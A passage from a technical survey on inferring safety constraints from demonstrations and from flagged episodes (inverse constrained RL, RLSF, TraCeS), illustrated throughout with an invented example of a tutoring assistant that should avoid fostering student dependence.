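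Qiu and colleagues compared the active learner with one whose starts and goals were random. For three obstacles with complicated shapes, using demonstrations from a simulated wheeled vehicle, the active learner classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of test points correctly, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% for the random learner. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.19% and 94.23%, so the active learner made about a seventh as many errors. Most of the difference was near the edges of the obstacles, where mistakes are dangerous. The active learner also did better on a real robot arm, but there they show the errors in pictures and give no accuracy figures, because the constraint has seven dimensions and is hard to sample.

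In these simulations the expert was a program that could solve any task on request. A human tutor could not supply as many demonstrations, so a few well-chosen ones would be very useful. In the three-session example, the most informative case is a student who already stands at $x=2$. If the tutor switches to coaching only there, one session gives more information about the limit than many sessions with an independent student. But a robot can start next to a wall without damage, whereas a student at $x=2$ is one solved exercise away from the point of no return. The learner would have to wait for such students to appear, or somebody would have to let students become that dependent.

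## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Well-chosen demonstrations show more precisely where a boundary lies, but no number of them fully determines the cost function. Two cost functions can explain the same expert's behavior equally well and still assign the harm a different severity or a different starting point.

### The scale of a cost

Multiplying every cost and the budget by the same positive number leaves a constraint unchanged, as Gaurav and colleagues already assumed in their method. Demonstrations therefore cannot determine the true scale of the costs.

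If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the cost of each step and raising the budget to match makes no difference either. Suppose a tutor may solve at most four exercises in 20 sessions. Each row of this table describes that rule:

| Cost of solving | Cost of coaching | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 14 |

In the last row, coaching has a cost even though it harms nobody, so interpreting the learned costs as amounts of harm would be wrong.

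Demonstrations under a hard constraint show even less about severity, because with a budget of zero, any positive value the cost function assigns to a forbidden step has the same effect. If a tutor avoids damaging either a student's confidence or their independence, the demonstrations do not show which harm would be worse. Weighing the two requires a common scale from another source.

A designer who reuses a learned cost still has to choose a budget on the same scale. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) limits each step's cost to the highest cost of any demonstrated step. This permits every demonstrated step, but a single extreme one sets the limit for all future behaviour.

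### A constraint or a penalty

Many of the methods in the last section run three nested searches, for the cost function $c$, the multiplier $\lambda$ and the policy. But $c$ and $\lambda$ affect the policy only through their product, $\lambda c$. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth proved in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the learner can drop the search for $\lambda$ if its candidate cost functions include all their own non-negative multiples. The learner then looks for a single penalty, $\tilde c=\lambda c$. This is a form of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

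Hugessen and colleagues tested a simpler approach, without an explicit constraint, against a standard version of Anwar and colleagues' algorithm on five simulated robots. The simpler approach broke the constraint less often. An improved version of it also earned more reward before its first violation, mainly because it discouraged the learner from putting any cost on the expert's own steps. Results varied widely between runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train their policies, so Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler approach is always better. Still, the tests give no evidence that a learner needs an explicit constraint to copy an expert on the original task.

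Soft constraints can be an exception. The tutor who may solve four exercises in 20 is an example, if we ignore dependence for now. Solving an exercise earns 0.2 more than coaching. If the penalty per solved exercise is below 0.2, the best policy is to solve all 20, and if it is above 0.2, the best policy is to solve none. At exactly 0.2, all policies are equally good, including solving all 20. If solving earned 0.5 more in another subject, the penalty there would have to be exactly 0.5, so no single penalty could explain the same tutor in both subjects. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove in general that some constrained problems have no penalty that rules out unsafe policies, and that experts who share a constraint need not share a penalty.

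With a hard constraint, problems arise when the task changes. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two routes, one of which passes through an unsafe state. The expert takes the safe route, so the learner gives the unsafe state a penalty just large enough to explain this choice (1.1 in the table).

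| Route | Reward, old task | After penalty | Reward, new task | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the unsafe state | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Around it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A small change in the rewards is enough to make the unsafe route the better one again. A hard constraint on the unsafe state would have kept the agent out whatever the new rewards were.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four grid worlds. The new versions raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled how often the agent's moves went wrong. The penalty method learned faster in the original worlds, but its policies entered forbidden squares in the new ones. Policies trained under the learned constraints stayed safe and approached the expert's reward.

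Learning the constraint separately takes more data. The upper bound on the number of samples is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the bound for a penalty, which is 100 times when $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 times when $\gamma=0.99$. The extra samples are used to estimate how much reward the expert gave up at each step. The safety guarantee covers only hard constraints, and only steps that are tempting and forbidden in both the old and the new task. A soft cost has no such guarantee, although it still transfers better than a penalty when the rewards change.

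Hugessen and colleagues nevertheless maintain that their method loses nothing in transfer. The two papers are compatible because they transfer different things. In the example with two routes, the penalty keeps its old size in the new task. Hugessen and colleagues would treat the learned penalty as a cost function, impose it as a constraint on the new task, and learn a new multiplier. This requires the penalty to behave like a proper cost, close to zero on the expert's steps and positive on forbidden ones, and their training method pushes it in that direction. A designer can therefore learn a constraint as if it were a penalty, but should not reuse it in a new task as a penalty of fixed size.

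If the reward is also unknown, the line between reward and constraint is a matter of choice. Jang and colleagues first learn one overall reward from the demonstrations. They then explain as much of it as possible with features the designer lists as relevant to the task, and treat the rest as the constraint. For a robot carrying a tray, the tray's position belongs to the task, so the habit of keeping the object upright ends up in the constraint. A tutor's behaviour is harder to divide. If the designer lists good teaching as part of the task, the tutor's coaching looks like part of the task too, which leaves little for a constraint on dependence to explain.

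### The set of costs that fit

Since the demonstrations do not single out one cost function, a learner can try to describe all of those that fit. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this the feasible cost set. To define it they use the *advantage* $A(s,a)$, which is the extra reward from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following the expert from then on. Each possible step falls into one of three groups:

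- The expert takes the action. Its expected total cost must equal the expert's own.
- The expert avoids the action although its advantage is positive. Its expected total cost must be higher than the expert's, since otherwise the expert would have taken it.
- The expert avoids the action and its advantage is zero or negative. The learner gives it no extra cost.

For a hard constraint, the cost of a tempting step is its advantage multiplied by a positive number that the demonstrations do not determine.

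The rule for the last group comes from a preference for the smallest explanation. Nothing in the data supports it, since the expert has no reason to take such an action even if it is harmless. In two of the four grid worlds that Yue and colleagues used, the learner's policy approached the expert's performance, but the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones because some forbidden squares lay where no efficient route would have gone.

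The paper also gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the whole set to within an error $\varepsilon$. A sample here is one observed step, together with what the expert would do in that state. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$n \;\le\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2\, S A}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ grows as the smallest positive advantage shrinks, and also contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Halving the error therefore quadruples the bound, and so, roughly, does halving the smallest amount of reward that the expert gave up. The discount factor matters far more. Counting all its appearances, the bound grows with the sixth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so going from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ makes it a million times larger. This is a worst case, and real problems may need far fewer samples.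 But a harm that takes months to develop calls for a discount factor close to 1, which is where the guarantee is weakest. The samples also come from an agent that explores the environment, which would be unacceptable with real students.

Lindner and colleagues resolve the ambiguity the opposite way, by accepting only policies whose average behaviour is a mixture of the demonstrated ones. If one tutor solves two exercises in 20 and another solves four, a policy that solves three is safe, because a mixture of two policies that each stay within a budget also stays within it. The method needs neither the tutors' rewards nor a model of the environment. They also prove that no larger set of policies is certain to be safe, because for any policy outside the mixtures, some combination of rewards and constraints would make every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe. A tutor who solves five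 exercises might therefore do harm, and so might one who solves only one, since the demonstrations do not rule out harm from too much coaching.

A learner that chooses the smallest constraint may permit harm, while one that allows only behaviour proven safe will forbid much that is harmless. The demonstrations alone are not enough to determine which mistake is worse.

### The point of no return

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under ideal conditions, a learner with unlimited demonstrations finds a larger region than the harm itself. This region, the *backward reachable tube*, contains the *failure set* $\mathcal F$, which is the states in which the harm has already happened, and all the states from which the agent can no longer avoid it. For example, a car touching a tree is in the failure set, while a car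 one metre from the tree at high speed is only in the tube.

The first step of the proof compares two experts with the same reward and the same dynamics, meaning the rules by which actions change the state. One must avoid the failure set, and the other must avoid the whole tube. The first expert can never enter the tube, because from there it would end up in the failure set. The second also avoids the failure set, because the tube contains it. The two experts therefore choose from the same policies and behave identically. Demonstrations cannot show which instruction an expert was following, regardless of the reward function or the number of demonstrations.

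The second step shows which set the learner returns. It rests on these premises:

1. The expert never enters the failure set.
2. The expert's choices are partly random, so that over time it visits every state outside the tube.
3. The learner starts with no constraint and visits every state.
4. The learner can choose any function of the state as its cost, and finds the best one exactly.

Let $\rho(s)$ be how often a policy visits state $s$. The cost that best separates the learner's visits from the expert's is then

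$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)} .$$

It is infinite in every state the expert never visits, and the first two premises imply that those states are exactly the tube. The second premise is the least realistic, though demonstrations of several tasks make it easier to satisfy.

In the tutoring example the failure set is $x\ge 8$, where the student can no longer work alone. Dependence rises by itself from 3 upwards, so the tube is $x\ge 3$. If the relationship has no planned end and the tutor knows about the harm, the tutor lets $x$ reach 0, 1 and 2 but never 3, and the learner recovers a ban on $x\ge 3$. The demonstrations do not show whether the tutor was worried about level 3, 5 or 8.

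The result holds only if the relationship is open-ended. A tutor hired for 20 sessions could hold the student's dependence at 2 for the first 15, then solve every exercise in the last five and finish with dependence at 7, without ever seeing the harm. A learner that ignored the session number would conclude from such demonstrations that levels 3 to 7 are safe, and the student would leave with a dependence that any further sessions would increase.

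Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car that must steer around a circular obstacle while random forces push it. They compared an agile car with a less agile one whose speed and steering could change only about half as much. For each car, they trained experts on about 200 pairs of start and goal positions, with the obstacle's location given, and applied the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues to the experts' demonstrations. They also computed the true tubes numerically. The less agile car had a larger tube because it had to start turning earlier, and its learned constraint was also larger. Both learned constraints resembled the corresponding tubes. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations, which were limited because each extra task requires training another policy.

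For the agile car, the tube was hardly bigger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this is why these methods seemed to recover the failure set in earlier work, which mostly used agile robots. The test covers only one simple system, but the argument behind it is not specific to cars.

The tube is the more useful of the two sets for prevention. An assistant that only knew to avoid $x\ge 8$ would have to work out for itself that the student must stay below 3. If it looked just one session ahead, it would see no danger until the student was at 7, four sessions too late. With a ban on $x\ge 3$, looking one session ahead is enough, because the constraint already includes the expert's knowledge of how dependence develops.

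In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) train a safety filter, a program that changes an agent's action only when that action would lead into danger. Training such a filter normally requires labelling each state by whether the agent can still stay safe from there. Yang and Sibai take these labels from a constraint learned from demonstrations. In four simulated environments, the filter performed about as well as one trained with the true labels. They warn that the constraint becomes too strict if the expert strays from its usual behaviour for reasons unrelated to safety.

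### One student's limit

The tube depends on the dynamics as well as on the harm, so a constraint learned from one student may not suit another. Suppose a more resilient student can still recover at levels 3 and 4, so the learned ban on $x\ge 3$ is stricter than this student needs. With these invented numbers, the assistant can solve 11 exercises over the first 20 sessions under the strict limit and 12 under the right one, so the extra caution makes little difference.

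The same ban comes one level too late for a more vulnerable student, whose dependence reinforces itself from level 2. An assistant that checks only whether the next session would take $x$ to 3 will let the student reach 2, and from there the harm is certain. An assistant with a correct model of this student would predict that 2 leads to 3 and stop earlier, but the designer has no correct model of how dependence develops.

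Qadri and colleagues analyse the same cases for robots, assuming that the new robot plans with a correct model of its own movements. A constraint from a very agile robot then works well on a clumsier one, because the constraint is close to the true failure set and the clumsier robot adds its own safety margin. A constraint from a clumsy robot makes an agile one too cautious. A constraint from a moderately agile robot already includes a margin, so a clumsier robot that adds its own may avoid states that are safe for it.

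A learner can also mistake a demonstrator's limits for a rule. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies learners that can take actions unavailable to their demonstrators. For example, a human tutor is asleep at two in the morning and can't answer questions. A learner that expects reward for every answer could infer that answering at that hour is forbidden. This mistake might even protect the student, since limited access to help may be part of what keeps students independent of human tutors. But if a designer corrected it by telling the learner that the tutor had no choice, the demonstrations would contain no evidence about whether help at any hour is safe.

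To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all of the constraints forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so this would keep it and remove states from which failure is unavoidable under only some dynamics. They have not tested this. With students whose dependence becomes self-reinforcing at 3, 5 and 7, the tutors' demonstrations would give constraints that forbid states from 3, 5 and 7 upwards, which overlap at $x\ge 7$. That is close to the true threshold of 8, but only because one student could still recover at 6 and a tutor was willing to go that far.

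The overlap would be less useful for prevention than the separate constraints, unless the designer also had a model of the next student. The method is also fragile, because a state drops out of the overlap if any one constraint permits it. A single tutor who let a student come to harm would therefore remove the true failure set from the overlap.

### An expert who does not see the harm

The theorem assumes that the expert never enters the failure set. This is reasonable for collisions, because a driver notices a crash. But a tutor may never find out that a student has become dependent, especially if the tutor sees only completed exercises.

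A tutor who is unaware of the harm behaves like an agent with no constraint. In the three-session example, ten demonstrations from such a tutor would almost certainly include one that reaches $x=3$, and the method of Scobee and Sastry would then rule out the true constraint. In the formula above, the tutor and the unconstrained learner visit each state equally often, so the ratio is 1 and the learned cost is zero everywhere. More demonstrations from this tutor would strengthen the evidence for the false conclusion that no state is harmful.

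Some guarantees in this field allow for imperfect experts, but mostly experts who are bad at earning reward. Lindner and colleagues accept demonstrations from experts who are far from optimal, as long as those experts are safe. Kim and colleagues' guarantee also covers suboptimal experts, but it only limits the learner's harm to about as much as the expert caused, which may be a lot.

Occasional lapses are less of a problem. Hugessen and colleagues trained on data for a simulated robot in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trajectories contained at least one violation. Even at 80%, both their method and the standard ICRL algorithm produced policies with almost no violations. A likely reason is that an expert with lapses still enters the forbidden region less often than an agent that only maximizes reward, which leaves a difference to learn from that is missing when the expert is unaware.

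However, the expert does not have to understand the harm, as long as their behaviour responds to it. A tutor may coach because of a professional tradition, which may have survived because students taught this way did better. The demonstrations would then contain knowledge that no tutor could put into words. Such a response to harm is hard to count on with AI systems, because nobody has decades of experience with a tutor that is available at every hour and can give answers indefinitely.

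*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of having too few demonstrations. Its method estimates how acceptable a trajectory is as a range of values between 0 and 1, which is wide when there is little evidence. The user picks a confidence level, say 90%, and the method uses the value that the true one should exceed with that probability. The aim is a constraint that is, with 90% confidence, at least as strict as the real one. The constraint is very strict when there are few demonstrations, and can relax as more arrive and the range narrows. If a policy trained under the constraint earns less reward than the user requires, the method reports that the demonstrations are insufficient, and the user can collect more.

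This is a sensible way to handle scarce data, but Subramanian and colleagues assume that every demonstration is optimal and obeys the true constraint. If the tutors are unaware of the harm, each new demonstration wrongly counts as evidence that dependence is safe, and the method relaxes the constraint. The 90% figure accounts for the small sample but not for the possibility that the experts are wrong.

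*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) addresses demonstrations from experts who want different things. Its method sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups, estimates each group's preferences, and looks for constraints that all the groups share. It was tested on a 6-by-6 grid with 20 trajectories, half from an expert who liked walking on grass and half from one who preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. The method separated the two preferences and found the water squares, but it also marked as forbidden some harmless squares that neither expert had visited. With tutors, the method could help separate those who coach because they enjoy it from those who would rather solve the exercise themselves but hold back.

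The method of Shah and colleagues does not help with experts who are unaware of a constraint because, like the method of Scobee and Sastry, it discards any constraint that even one demonstration violates. Shah and colleagues assume that all experts obey the same constraints, so their method cannot represent an expert who doesn't know one of them.

A method that learned a separate constraint for each group might at least detect that some tutors stop at $x=2$ and others do not. But the first group could be too cautious or the second could be doing harm, and the demonstrations would be the same in either case. Finding out which is true requires checking what happened to the students.

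## Learning a cost from flagged episodes

Records of student outcomes contain information that demonstrations lack. If a teacher looks back at each run of 20 sessions and flags the runs that left the student unable to work alone, a learning algorithm can compare flagged runs with accepted ones, even if no tutor knew about the harm at the time. But the teacher gives only one yes-or-no answer for all 20 sessions, while a constrained agent needs a cost for each session.

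### Giving every step its episode's label

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a 2024 method by Chirra and colleagues, works in rounds. The agent runs its current policy, and a judge labels some of the trajectories. RLSF then updates the cost function, and the agent improves its policy under the new cost. The judge can label whole trajectories or divide them into segments, and flags a segment if any step in it is unsafe. RLSF assumes that the designer knows the budget and that each step costs either 0 or 1, depending only on the current state and action.

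Let $p(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the obvious model multiplies them:

$$p(\text{segment is safe})=\prod_t p(s_t,a_t).$$

Choosing $p$ to make the judge's labels as probable as possible fails on long segments. An untrained network might give every step a probability of about 0.5, so the predicted probability that a 500-step segment is safe is about $10^{-151}$. If the judge flagged that segment, changing any single step's score barely changes the probability of the flag, so the learner gets no information from it. The opposite problem occurs when every score is very close to 1. The predicted probability of a flag is then almost zero, so a flagged segment produces an enormous correction. When Chirra and colleagues tried this method with labels on whole trajectories, the gradients either vanished or exploded.

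They solve this by giving each step the label of its segment. For a flagged segment, they replace the probability that at least one step is unsafe, $1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$, with the probability that all of them are, $\prod_t (1-p(s_t,a_t))$. This mislabels most of the steps in a flagged segment, but it turns the problem into ordinary classification of individual steps. The new loss is never smaller than the original, so making it small makes the original small too.

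The best solution has a simple form. Let $d_g(s,a)$ be how often a step occurs in accepted segments and $d_b(s,a)$ how often it occurs in flagged ones. Then

$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)},$$

and the learned cost is 1 if $p^*$ is below one half and 0 otherwise. In other words, a step is forbidden if it occurs more often in bad company than in good.

In the tutoring example, suppose the records contain 20 accepted runs and 10 flagged ones. In the accepted runs, the assistant solves exercises when dependence $x$ is 0 or 1 and coaches when $x$ is 2. In the flagged runs, it always solves them. The counts are as follows.

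| Step | Times in accepted runs | Times in flagged runs | $p^*$ | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve at $x=0$ | 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Solve at $x=1$ | 200 | 10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Coach at $x=2$ | 180 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solve at $x=2$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Solve at each higher level | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The harm is visible only from $x=8$, but the learned cost starts with solving at $x=2$, the step that makes the harm unavoidable. Strictly speaking, this is an overestimate, since a student at $x=3$ can still work alone, but it is useful because an agent that avoids every step that has a cost will start coaching in time.

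Other overestimates are less useful. Solving at $x=0$ is harmless, but with 30 flagged runs instead of 10, it would have a $p^*$ of 0.4 and become forbidden. Every run begins at $x=0$, so the score there depends only on how many runs of each kind the designer collected.

A truly unsafe step never occurs in an accepted segment, so its $d_g$ is zero and its learned cost is 1. The learned cost can therefore overstate the true cost but never understate it, and any policy that stays within the budget under the learned cost also does so under the true cost. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, that the data cover every possible step, and that the cost is a function of the recorded state. The last assumption fails if the record leaves out the student's dependence, as a later section explains. The proof also applies only to the exact optimum, which a neural network approximates.

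### Where one label per episode was not enough

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios, using a script with access to the true cost to label the agent's behavior. In seven of the benchmark tasks, the budget was zero and each label covered a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. RLSF generally worked well in these tasks. A simulated HalfCheetah exceeded its speed limit in 0.06% of steps and earned a reward of 2,113, compared with 2,787 for the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost. In the Point Circle task, where a robot must circle without crossing a boundary, RLSF broke the constraint in 1.9% of steps. Two baselines that imitate accepted episodes broke it in 11.4% and 35.2% of steps, even though they received a label for every episode.

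The other seven environments needed a label for every step. These were the three driving scenarios and the four Goal and Push benchmark tasks, in which a robot moves among small obstacles. The robot touches an obstacle so briefly that a label on a long episode does little to identify the step responsible. With longer segments in Point Goal, the learned cost was far too high and performance dropped. Point Circle used about 890 labels, one for each episode. Point Goal used about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps, which required nearly 8 million labels, a number that a script can supply but a human teacher cannot.

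The driving scenarios had a different problem. An untrained driver is so dangerous that almost any long segment contains a violation, so the judge would have flagged nearly all of them. Sabato and Tishby (2011) describe the general case in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, which studies learning from "bags" of items, where a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative item, all the labels are the same, and a learner can't tell the two kinds of item apart no matter how much data it has.

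Overestimates also tend to persist. If the learned cost of a harmless step is too high, the policy avoids that step and never produces the accepted episodes that would correct the mistake. If the cost of a harmful step is too low, the policy takes the step and the judge flags the result, which helps correct the estimate. Chirra and colleagues suggest that persistent overestimates are one reason their agents became too cautious when the method discarded old labels. They also tried adding a constant to the budget to offset the overestimate. This raised performance on the one task they tested, but the safety guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, and the size of the overestimate is unknown.

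The learned costs carried over to a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned them with the simple Point robot, leaving out everything about the robot's own body to make the transfer possible. They then used the costs to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is harder to control. On the Circle task, Doggo broke the constraint in 0.18% of steps with the learned cost, against 0.63% with the true cost, and earned somewhat less reward (2.00 against 2.69).

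Two later methods by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026), learn a cost for each step. They require flagged trajectories to have a higher total cost than unlabelled ones, so nobody has to certify any trajectory as safe.

### Splitting the label into credits

Unlike RLSF, TraCeS (Low and colleagues) doesn't require a known budget or a judge who objects to single steps. The judge may have an unstated tolerance, accepting three lapses in an episode but not thirty, even if no particular lapse is unacceptable by itself. This is closer to how harm builds up in a relationship.

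TraCeS assumes that violations are irreversible. Once a trajectory becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable, so the label changes at most once as the prefix grows. Dependence in the tutoring example fits this assumption because it never falls after reaching 3. The assumption would not hold for a student who loses trust in an assistant and later regains it.

The method trains a network to estimate $P_t$, the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable after step $t$. The *credit* of a step is the factor by which it changes this probability:

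$$q_t=\frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}},\qquad P_T=q_0\,q_1\cdots q_T ,$$

where the probability before the first step is 1. Irreversibility means that the probability can only fall or stay the same, so the network restricts every credit to between 0 and 1. A credit near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation, and a credit near 0 marks a sudden drop. The cost of a step is then

$$\tilde c_t=-\log q_t .$$

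Suppose the estimated probability is 0.95 after each of the first two steps and 0.38 after the third. The credits are then 0.95, 1 and 0.4, and the costs are 0.05, 0 and 0.92. The logarithm turns the product of credits into a sum of costs, the form that constrained reinforcement learning requires.

This is again a product of probabilities fitted directly to the labels, an approach Chirra and colleagues had found unstable. Low and colleagues add logarithms instead of multiplying small numbers, and they don't let the logarithm of any credit fall below −7. They also usually have labels at several points in an episode, so some of the products are short. The network reads the steps in order and keeps a running summary of them, so an action's cost can depend on what came before it.

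### A budget without a known threshold

Since the judge's tolerance is unknown, the designer chooses a different number, $d$, which is the share of episodes that should be acceptable. Low and colleagues use $d=0.9$. The average of the predicted probabilities should then be at least 0.9, but an average of products is not yet an average of sums. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, connects the two:

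$$\log \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t q_t\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log q_t\Big].$$

If the right-hand side is at least $\log d$, so is the left. Changing the signs gives an ordinary constraint with a known budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Big]\le -\log d ,$$

which is 0.105 when $d=0.9$.

This constraint is stricter than the original one. Suppose nine episodes in ten are certain to be acceptable, and the tenth has a 0.01 predicted probability of being acceptable. The average probability is 0.901, which meets the target. But the tenth episode has a cost of 4.6, which brings the average cost to 0.46, more than four times the budget of 0.105. To stay within budget, the policy would have to reduce such episodes to about one in 44. This side effect is welcome because a policy can meet an ordinary budget while severely harming a few people.

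Low and colleagues also derive a limit on how much stricter the constraint can be. The limit depends on how much the predicted probabilities vary between episodes, so the gap should shrink as training stabilizes. For long episodes, the limit is too loose to be informative, and they describe it as a worst-case check.

TraCeS applies this caution only to its predicted probabilities, so if the network wrongly gives harmful episodes a 0.99 probability of being safe, the policy can meet the budget and still do harm. Unlike RLSF, TraCeS has no proof that it never understates a cost.

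### Different credits for the same label

A label at the end of an episode determines only the product of the credits. Take an episode of three steps, and suppose that judges flag half of all episodes that look exactly like it. Each of these three explanations fits perfectly:

| Explanation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first step did it | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The last step did it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
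| All contributed equally | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.5 |

The total cost is 0.693 in every row, so more labels at the end of the same episode would not help tell the explanations apart. Labels after the first step would, because judges would already have flagged half of the episodes by then under the first explanation and none under the second.

Low and colleagues therefore call the credits surrogates that are useful for control, and do not claim to recover the hidden cost. Sometimes there is no single correct way to divide the blame. If an assistant solves three exercises in a row and takes a student from $x=0$ to $x=3$, coaching in any one session would have kept the student from reaching $x=3$. Each session was necessary for that outcome, so any division of the blame among them fits the facts equally well.

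The division of cost among steps may not matter for training on the original task. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) proves that moving cost between steps changes neither which policies stay within the budget nor which of them is best, provided that every episode keeps its total. The same reasoning applies to credits with equal products. But the proof adds up costs without a discount. With $\gamma=0.9$, a cost of 1 counts in full in the first session but as only 0.14 in the twentieth, so two divisions with equal totals can lead to different policies. The division also matters if a designer reuses the learned cost on a new task, uses it to block single actions, or reads it as an account of what went wrong.

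Other episodes can narrow down the possibilities. If the first step also occurs in many accepted episodes, a low credit for it would contradict their labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for mathematical reasoning by language models, where the only label is whether the final answer was right and the aim is to find the first wrong step. The first attempt scored every prefix of a solution and used the worst score as the prediction for the whole. The model soon gave meaningful scores only to the last prefix. That prefix contains the entire solution, so the model could predict the label without locating the mistake.

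Jia and colleagues then replaced the worst score with a weighted average that gives every prefix some weight and suspicious prefixes more. They prove that, with suitable weights, the correct scores are the only best fit. The proof requires that correct prefixes in failed solutions also occur in successful ones, and that the ratio between their frequencies in the two groups has an upper limit.

The tutoring example breaks this condition. A student at $x=5$ can still work alone, so the harm has not happened. But as long as enough sessions remain, every run that reaches 5 ends with a flag. A learner therefore cannot use labels at the end to distinguish harm that has happened from harm that has become unavoidable. It would treat every level from 3 upwards as harmful, which is the same region that ideal demonstrations reveal.

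A label partway through the run would separate the two. A teacher who checks the student at $x=5$ sees that the student can still cope, and accepts the run so far. With this label, the learner can locate more precisely where the harm becomes visible, and it moves the cost to $x=8$, six sessions after the last chance to prevent the harm. An agent trained on many complete runs could still learn to stop at $x=2$, because it chooses actions by their expected future cost, but a program that looked only one session ahead could not.

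### Twelve simulated tasks

Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with other methods on 12 simulated robot tasks. The true cost counted unsafe steps, and an episode was acceptable if its total was at most 25. TraCeS received neither the cost nor the limit. RLSF received the limit, and its software supported only eight of the tasks. A simple baseline had to learn both a cost for each step and a threshold. The table gives the average cost of the final policies over eight training runs and the number of labeled episodes.

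| Task | Cost, RLSF | Cost, baseline | Cost, TraCeS | Labelled episodes, RLSF | Labelled episodes, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 1.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 2.6 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 3,422 | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 33.8 | 28.2 | 11.3 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 20.2 | 44.0 | 11.9 | 7,601 | 4,341 |
| Ant | 5.8 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 99.7 | 22.4 | 4,349 | 2,749 |
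| Hopper | 20.4 | 284.2 | 17.1 | 6,690 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 0.3 | 16.7 | 24.1 | 15,227 | 5,735 |
| AntRun | – | 33.3 | 21.4 | – | 6,521 |
| BallRun | – | 35.3 | 24.7 | – | 2,627 |
| CarRun | – | 13.3 | 23.3 | – | 8,832 |
| DroneRun | – | 18.1 | 13.6 | – | 3,494 |

TraCeS kept its average cost under the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks, while the baseline did so on five. Even a standard algorithm that knew the true cost exceeded the limit on five tasks, because the costs of policies of this kind tend to fluctuate around the limit. TraCeS's costs also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.5 on PointCircle2, for example, so some of its policies probably exceeded the limit.

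RLSF stayed far below the limit on five of its eight tasks, as one would expect from a method that overestimates costs. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks and used fewer labelled episodes on six.

Low and colleagues labelled the prefix every 20 steps on the first eight tasks, which gives 50 labels for an episode of 1,000 steps, and every 5 steps on the other four. Because violations are irreversible, a person would only need to identify the first checkpoint at which the episode had become unacceptable, and the remaining labels would follow. Both TraCeS and RLSF also started with an existing set of recorded episodes. Without it, TraCeS still stayed under the limit on the four tasks tested, but earned less reward.

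With only 1,000 labelled episodes per run, TraCeS again kept its average under 25 on all 12 tasks, while the baseline did so on two. But its reward fell, for example from 2,211 to 1,657 on Walker2d. The result also depends on choosing informative episodes to label, which the next section discusses.

Varying $d$ between 0.8 and 0.99 made little difference, although Hopper slightly exceeded the limit at 0.8. At 0.5, where half of the episodes may be unacceptable, all four tasks tested exceeded the limit, with average costs between 27 and 49. When Low and colleagues doubled the true limit to 50 without giving TraCeS the new limit, its policies adjusted to the new labels and stayed under 50 on all four tasks tested.

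### Wrong labels and fewer checkpoints

Human judges make mistakes, so Low and colleagues reversed some of the labels at random. Each run again had 1,000 labelled episodes, and the limit was 25.

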